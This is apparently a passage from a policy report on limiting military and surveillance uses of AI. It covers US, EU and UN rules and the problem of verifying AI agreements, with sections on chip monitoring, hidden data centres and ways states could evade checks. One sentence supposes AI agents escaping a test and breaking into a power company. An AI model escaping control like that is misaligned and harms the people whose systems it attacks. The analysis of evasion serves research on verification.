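But after a strike like the one in Minab, investigators could use the records to see what the system had recommended and why, instead of relying on anonymous officials. Enforcing the proposed rules would also take staff, and the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds.

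The committee's text protects Americans from surveillance less specifically than rival bills from several Democratic senators would. The House passed its own defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206. The bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

In early December, negotiators were still working on a final text. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some lawmakers feared disputes over the Iran war and spending levels would make the bill fail for the first time in decades. Party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill that Congress had to pass by 11 December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. So Congress had not yet enacted the new weapons rules or a new limit on AI surveillance.

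### The Geneva conference

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hoped that governments meeting in Geneva in November would agree to negotiate one. The five-day meeting was a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and landmines. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, and the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

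The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to A News, a Turkish outlet, the states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument". The group can recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or something weaker. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross said the states had missed an opportunity.

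Members of the convention decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block what a large majority supports. The United States and Russia voted against a similar UN resolution in 2025. The American government has long argued that existing law is enough and that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian deaths by being more accurate. States that lead in the technology also have a reason to keep it.

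The states also disagree about what they would regulate. International forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and a broad definition might cover missile defences that many countries already own.

The convention's one encouraging precedent is from 1995, when its members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. But those lasers were a single type of weapon that few armies thought they needed, whereas autonomy could be useful in almost every weapon an army has.

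If the experts finish on time, governments will have a text in late 2028. If governments chose to make it binding, it would bind only the states that ratified it.

### European exemptions

The European Union's AI Act (2024), the broadest binding law on AI in any large market, forbids some uses, including social scoring. It also prohibits police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack.

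Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation uses them, so a private contractor gets the same exemption as an army. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, police who want to run live facial recognition at a protest have to satisfy the Act, but an intelligence service running the same software on the same cameras to protect national security does not. A company that sells one system for both civilian and military use has to meet the Act's requirements for the civilian use.

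The exemption exists because the EU's member states have kept legal responsibility for their own national security. Their intelligence services are still bound by other law. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. The court still allowed bulk interception, but required safeguards at each stage, including independent approval at the start.

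The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, opened its own convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. It also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, human rights obligations and democratic institutions. This condition adds little, because it mostly repeats obligations the states already have.

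### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. As the Associated Press and Forbes reported, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

These commitments concern how the companies supervise themselves. None of the reported terms forbids any use of AI or restricts what a government does with a system it has bought. An auditor might help show whether a company keeps its own promises, but a company that had promised to let customers use its systems for any lawful purpose could easily pass the audit.

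### Binding law, policy and gaps

The table sorts the main limits by how hard they are to remove, as of early December 2026.

| Limit | Status | Who could remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks directed at civilians | Binding international law | States, by agreement |
| Warrant before police obtain a week of location records from a phone company | Binding in the United States | The Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment |
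| EU bans on social scoring and most live facial recognition by police | Binding, except for defence and national security | EU lawmakers |
| Appropriate human judgement over autonomous weapons | Pentagon policy | The defense secretary |
| A person selects every target in Maven | Pentagon policy | The defense secretary |
| Internal controls and audits under the White House accord | Voluntary | Each company |
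| Warrant before US agencies buy personal data or analyse it in bulk | No general rule | Congress would have to create one |
| International ban on fully autonomous weapons | Does not exist | States would have to agree on one |

Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Existing law mostly either doesn't cover these uses or leaves them to policies that a cabinet secretary can rewrite. A contract that relies on existing law therefore gives the least protection against the two uses that caused the dispute.

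Congress could close the gaps in American law without knowing much about future AI. It could require a warrant for records the government buys, and require a person to approve each attack on human beings. Both rules would still apply if the software became superintelligent. But they would bind only the United States, and a government that gave up autonomous weapons would want to know whether its rivals had done the same.

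## Can states verify that others use AI peacefully?

A government that gives up autonomous weapons runs the risk that its rivals will only pretend to do the same. Verification is how one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping an agreed rule. It works best on things inspectors can count, such as missiles or tonnes of nerve agent. A promise to use a technology peacefully is harder to check because it concerns what people intend. Governments made such promises about atomic energy and biology long before anyone proposed them for AI.

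### Sorting atomic work in 1946

In January 1946 a committee under the American diplomat Dean Acheson asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, how the world could use atomic energy without an arms race. They answered in March with *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which most people now call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

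The consultants sorted atomic work by what it made possible, regardless of intent. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of a bomb maker's three main problems: getting raw materials, turning them into plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. Mining uranium was therefore dangerous even if a country only wanted electricity. Safe activities, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, could not physically contribute to a weapon without major further steps.

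The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report on atomic energy proposed that an international agency run the dangerous work itself and leave the safe work to countries and companies. It argued that inspectors were unlikely to control national programmes, because inspection would breed suspicion and encourage deceit. Dean Acheson's committee, which had commissioned the report, agreed that an agency with "merely police-like powers" offered little hope. An agency that ran its own plants would also have the expertise to recognise misuse.

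The plan relied partly on "denatured" material, which is uranium or plutonium mixed with something that spoils it for bombs but not for reactors. The consultants thought a country that diverted denatured fuel from a power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons, which would give other countries that long to respond.

Within weeks the State Department (1946) published a statement to correct public misunderstanding of how much safety denaturing could offer. People later gave up on denaturing plutonium, because chemists can remove any other element mixed into it and bomb makers can use its other isotopes too. In 1977 the US government disclosed that it had exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium 15 years earlier. Diluting uranium works better, because a country needs an enrichment plant to reverse it.

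The Soviet Union did not accept the American plan based on the report, so the world ended up with the arrangement the consultants distrusted, in which international inspectors check national programmes. Inspection has worked better than the consultants feared where inspectors can measure plutonium and uranium and check that the totals add up. It did much worse at finding what countries had not declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been working secretly on a bomb, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly.

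An early superintelligent system would be hard to fit into the 1946 scheme. Nobody knows how to make a general model unusable for weapons work, as denaturing was meant to do for nuclear fuel. The owner of a data centre could also switch it from medical to military work far faster than anyone could turn reactor fuel into a bomb.

### A "peaceful" explosion and a secret germ programme

Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, on the understanding that India would use them only for peaceful purposes. Both countries relied on India's word rather than on inspections. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. That description was more plausible then than it is now, because American and Soviet engineers had also tried using nuclear explosives for excavation.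 Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

A peaceful nuclear explosive and a bomb are physically much the same, so no measurement could have shown whether India had broken its promise. Supplier countries responded by making inspections a condition of many sales. A promise to use an AI system only for peaceful purposes would have the same weakness if it left each government to decide what counts as peaceful. A government could describe a system that tracks dissidents as a public safety tool, and the software would look the same whichever purpose it served.

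The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, also bases its ban on purpose. It prohibits germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The drafters had little choice, because vaccine makers and weapons makers may grow the same bacteria in similar tanks. But the convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

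The Soviet government helped to sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its germ weapons programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued about the cause until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had been responsible. Much of what outsiders know about the programme came from defectors.

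The Chemical Weapons Convention also permits chemicals for peaceful purposes, but it adds lists of chemicals, declared quantities and inspectors. A rule about purpose can therefore work if inspectors have something physical to measure instead. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test, because researchers cannot yet examine a model's inner workings and reach a conclusion that all experts would accept.

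### Six layers of checks on a data centre

Most proposals for verifying AI rules start with the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Suppose a country declares that a data centre with 10,000 chips spent 90 days on drug research. A verifier would have to establish four things:

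1. The chips really did the declared work.
2. The declared work obeys the rules.
3. The data centre did no other large job.
4. The country has no other large data centre that it has not declared.

A country that cheated carefully would target the weakest check. If the first three checks each had a 95% chance of catching a violation, and inspectors had a 10% chance of finding a secret data centre, the country would build one.

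Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. If fully developed, each could in principle cover all four points, so one layer could fail without the whole system failing.

| Layer | How it works | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chip runs only approved system software and signs a record of its work | Which code, data and model produced a result | Attackers have broken similar features |
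| Network taps | Separate devices copy a random sample of the data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, heat and electromagnetic signals, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | How much computing the chips did, and whether the declared results are genuine | Small violations disappear in measurement error |
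| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward | Whatever an employee knows | A state can choose loyal staff and watch them |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about an agreed range of subjects | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Hidden sites and secret orders | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

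No company or government would hand its best model to a rival for checking. Baker and colleagues therefore propose running some of the analysis on a small computer cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply the machines and make sure that they ran the tests correctly. The inspected side would control all information that left the cluster, which might be only "pass" or "fail".

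The sensors would work a little like an audit of nuclear material. In the example, the data centre has 10,000 × 90 = 900,000 chip-days to account for. If the declared research explains only 800,000 of them, inspectors would want to know what happened to the rest. But suppose that the sensors are accurate only to within 5%. The country could then hide 45,000 chip-days, which is 500 chips working for the whole 90 days. If each does 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would complete

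500 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations,

almost four times the limit for new training runs in the draft treaty on superintelligence. An error that sounds small could therefore hide a banned training run, and it could certainly hide a surveillance project.

Records from inside the chip would be much more precise, if states could trust them. Versions of the necessary features already exist, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some of them to test a model without seeing its confidential details. But Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student with a laptop who broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020. Companies usually can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

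The verification layers that depend on people need no new hardware. They rely on large groups being hard to keep quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for an early version of Gemini, though these numbers may fall as AI does more of the work. Surveillance raises this report's hardest question, and a surveillance office needs far fewer people than a company that trains a leading model, so it would have fewer potential whistleblowers.

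### Chips that keep to a rule

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a proposed security processor attached to an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. It could report what the chip has done or block work that breaks a rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rival states could use it.

Each state would worry that the other had hidden a back door in the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build one, with the device locking itself if the two disagreed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, the chance of finding at least one of *n* compromised devices would be

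1 − 0.999ⁿ.

That gives a 63% chance of discovering a batch of 1,000, but only a 1% chance for a batch of 10. The sample would deter a state that wanted to train a large model on compromised chips, but would do little to stop one that wanted to steal a model, because a single compromised device might be enough.

Aarne and Petrie also consider putting the devices in weapons. Two countries might want to prove to each other that their drones cannot attack without a human decision. The device could perhaps require an electronic approval before each attack, but it could not detect whether the person approving it had looked at the target. Engineers would also have to prevent an army from replacing the device with an unrestricted chip when a war starts, and prove this to the other side without revealing how the drone works.

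A more speculative idea is a chip that detects that it is part of a military system and shuts itself down. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would work. A chip would have trouble detecting that it was flying a drone, and more trouble detecting whether the drone carried a bomb or a parcel. Detection would be no easier in a data centre, where the same model might summarise intercepted messages for an air force and customer complaints for an airline.

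Even if the device were reliable, a government could still use older or secret chips that lacked it. Other states would have to find those chips some other way.

### How small a data centre can hide

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that owners have hidden. They sorted the measures in eight earlier proposals by problem and found that most attention had gone to monitored data centres.

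New chips are the easiest to track. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures almost all of those chips. In the worst case, states could halt production at a handful of factories.

Finding old chips is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch found the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would still have no known owner after a thorough search.

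The building gives away a large data centre mainly through its cooling equipment:

| Size, in Nvidia H100 chips | Power | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

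In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than the software did in this single study, but the test did not involve a government trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go unnoticed if it were deliberately concealed, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

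The draft treaty on superintelligence would require owners to declare any group of more than 16 AI chips. Satellites begin to detect groups reliably at about 600 times that size. For groups between those sizes, states would depend on sales records, informants and whistleblowers.

### From the chip to its purpose

A verifier who shows that a data centre exists still knows little about its purpose. The verifier has to answer a series of questions, each harder than the last.

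| Question | Best evidence | Why it may fail | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the chips exist? | Factory records, satellite images, power use | Small or concealed sites | Moderate for large sites, severe for small ones |
| Did a large training run take place? | Repeated samples of the work, power readings, staff | False records, or a run hidden within measurement error | Hard, but probably achievable with more research |
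| Which model is running? | Signed records from the chip, comparison of answers | Insecure chips, or a copy of the model elsewhere | Harder, because running a model takes few chips |
| What is it for? | Requests, data, and what people do with the answers | Peaceful and hostile work can look the same | Often impossible from the hardware alone |

A training run for a leading model occupies thousands of chips for months, so it shows up in power use, purchases and staffing. After training, the owner can copy the model in minutes and run it on far less equipment. An inspector may be able to compare the model's answers with those of an approved model, but only on the machines the owner chooses to show.

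Inspectors who know which model a state is running still cannot tell whether it is being used peacefully, because hostile requests can look like ordinary office work. They would have to read the requests and often find out what happened next.

A surveillance project can also be very small. By the earlier estimate, a small model could read all US residents' messages for $35 million a year. If an advanced chip rents for $2 an hour, that money would pay for about 2,000 chips:

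$35,000,000 ÷ ($2 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 2,000.

This estimate is rough, since the price includes the seller's profit and the seller's chips may be more efficient. But it suggests that a government could read all of a large country's messages with a fifth of the smallest amount of computing power that satellites can reliably detect. A government would need about 60 chips for a country of 10 million people, and these would fit inside the container. The Malian surveillance platform already runs its models on local machines.

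Baker and colleagues deliberately leave such projects out of their plan, because inspectors would have to intrude on universities, businesses and perhaps homes to check every small computer. They concede that dangerous uses may not need large scale and note that small systems may often be enough for narrow military work.

States could avoid the question of purpose, as the consultants of 1946 did, by limiting what each state can do. Aarne and Petrie discuss a cap on each country's total computing power, which states could check by tracking chips. A cap would slow an arms race without states having to read each other's secrets. It would also deprive hospitals and laboratories of computing power, and a government that stayed under the cap could still use all its computing power for weapons.

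### Military sites and the privacy of citizens

A military data centre holds war plans, which are more sensitive than a drug company's commercial secrets, and the inspectors may come from the country in those plans. Even a power meter could be useful to an enemy if it showed that planners had suddenly started working through the night. Each side would also fear that the other's sensors contained hidden equipment for spying or sabotage.

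Aarne and Petrie suggest cutting a military data centre off from all outside networks and letting only short statements of compliance leave it. This could work for a rule on the size of training runs, because the test only has to check a number. A ban on autonomous attacks would need a test that can recognise an attack plan. The host state might disguise its plans to pass if it could read the test, and would worry about what else the test was looking for if it couldn't.

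Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem. A country without nuclear weapons can withdraw uranium from normal inspection to fuel a submarine, because the submarine's reactor is secret military technology but not a weapon. A similar exemption for AI would remove the most important sites from inspection.

Checking for domestic surveillance could itself invade privacy, because a foreign inspector might have to look through citizens' messages to confirm that an agency was not reading them. Automated checks that reported only violations would reduce the intrusion, but someone would still have to make sure that the agency had not moved the forbidden work to another building. The government would also have little reason to cooperate, because a ban on domestic surveillance does little for its security.

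### What states could use now

Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban on research into more powerful AI, and many of them would also work for other rules. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, and five at the use of known chips. The last three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

Some verification methods could start quickly. Governments already interview people and gather intelligence. They could also protect and pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It offers them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could offer asylum to an informant's family and station inspectors permanently at AI companies, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Scher also suggests having several employees from different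 departments regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is under way, though he expects this to fail against a skilled adversary.

A legal right to inspect is not enough if nobody uses it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has ever made such a demand.

Scher lists checks on what chips are doing among the technical methods that need substantial research. Software that reads every request to a model might come closest to showing what the model is used for, and companies already run such software on their own services. But proving to a foreign inspector that the software reads every request would be much harder, and it would have to cover nearly every relevant group of chips. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the checks on hardware until engineers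 make substantial progress on them. They recommend pilot projects and trial attacks on the equipment before anyone relies on it.

Chips that leave the factory untracked today may be impossible to find later, so states could begin registering new chips before they agree on what to forbid. A registry would not reveal what the chips are used for, but it would make secret data centres harder to supply.

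Verification tools can also serve the abuses that they are supposed to prevent. Scher warns that bad actors could use them for political repression.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have made only a modest start. After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios reported that the US government had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The announcements did not include a limit on use that either country could verify.

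The incident channel could still be useful. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. Officials in Washington could call Beijing and explain that nobody had ordered an attack. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe them, perhaps within hours.

Aarne and Petrie point out that a data centre with trustworthy records of its work could support such an explanation. The records could also back up a warning that a model had behaved dangerously, which a rival might otherwise dismiss as a trick to slow it down. Verifying these claims would be far easier than verifying peaceful use across a whole country, because each concerns one event at a known site and the owner wants the other side to learn the truth.
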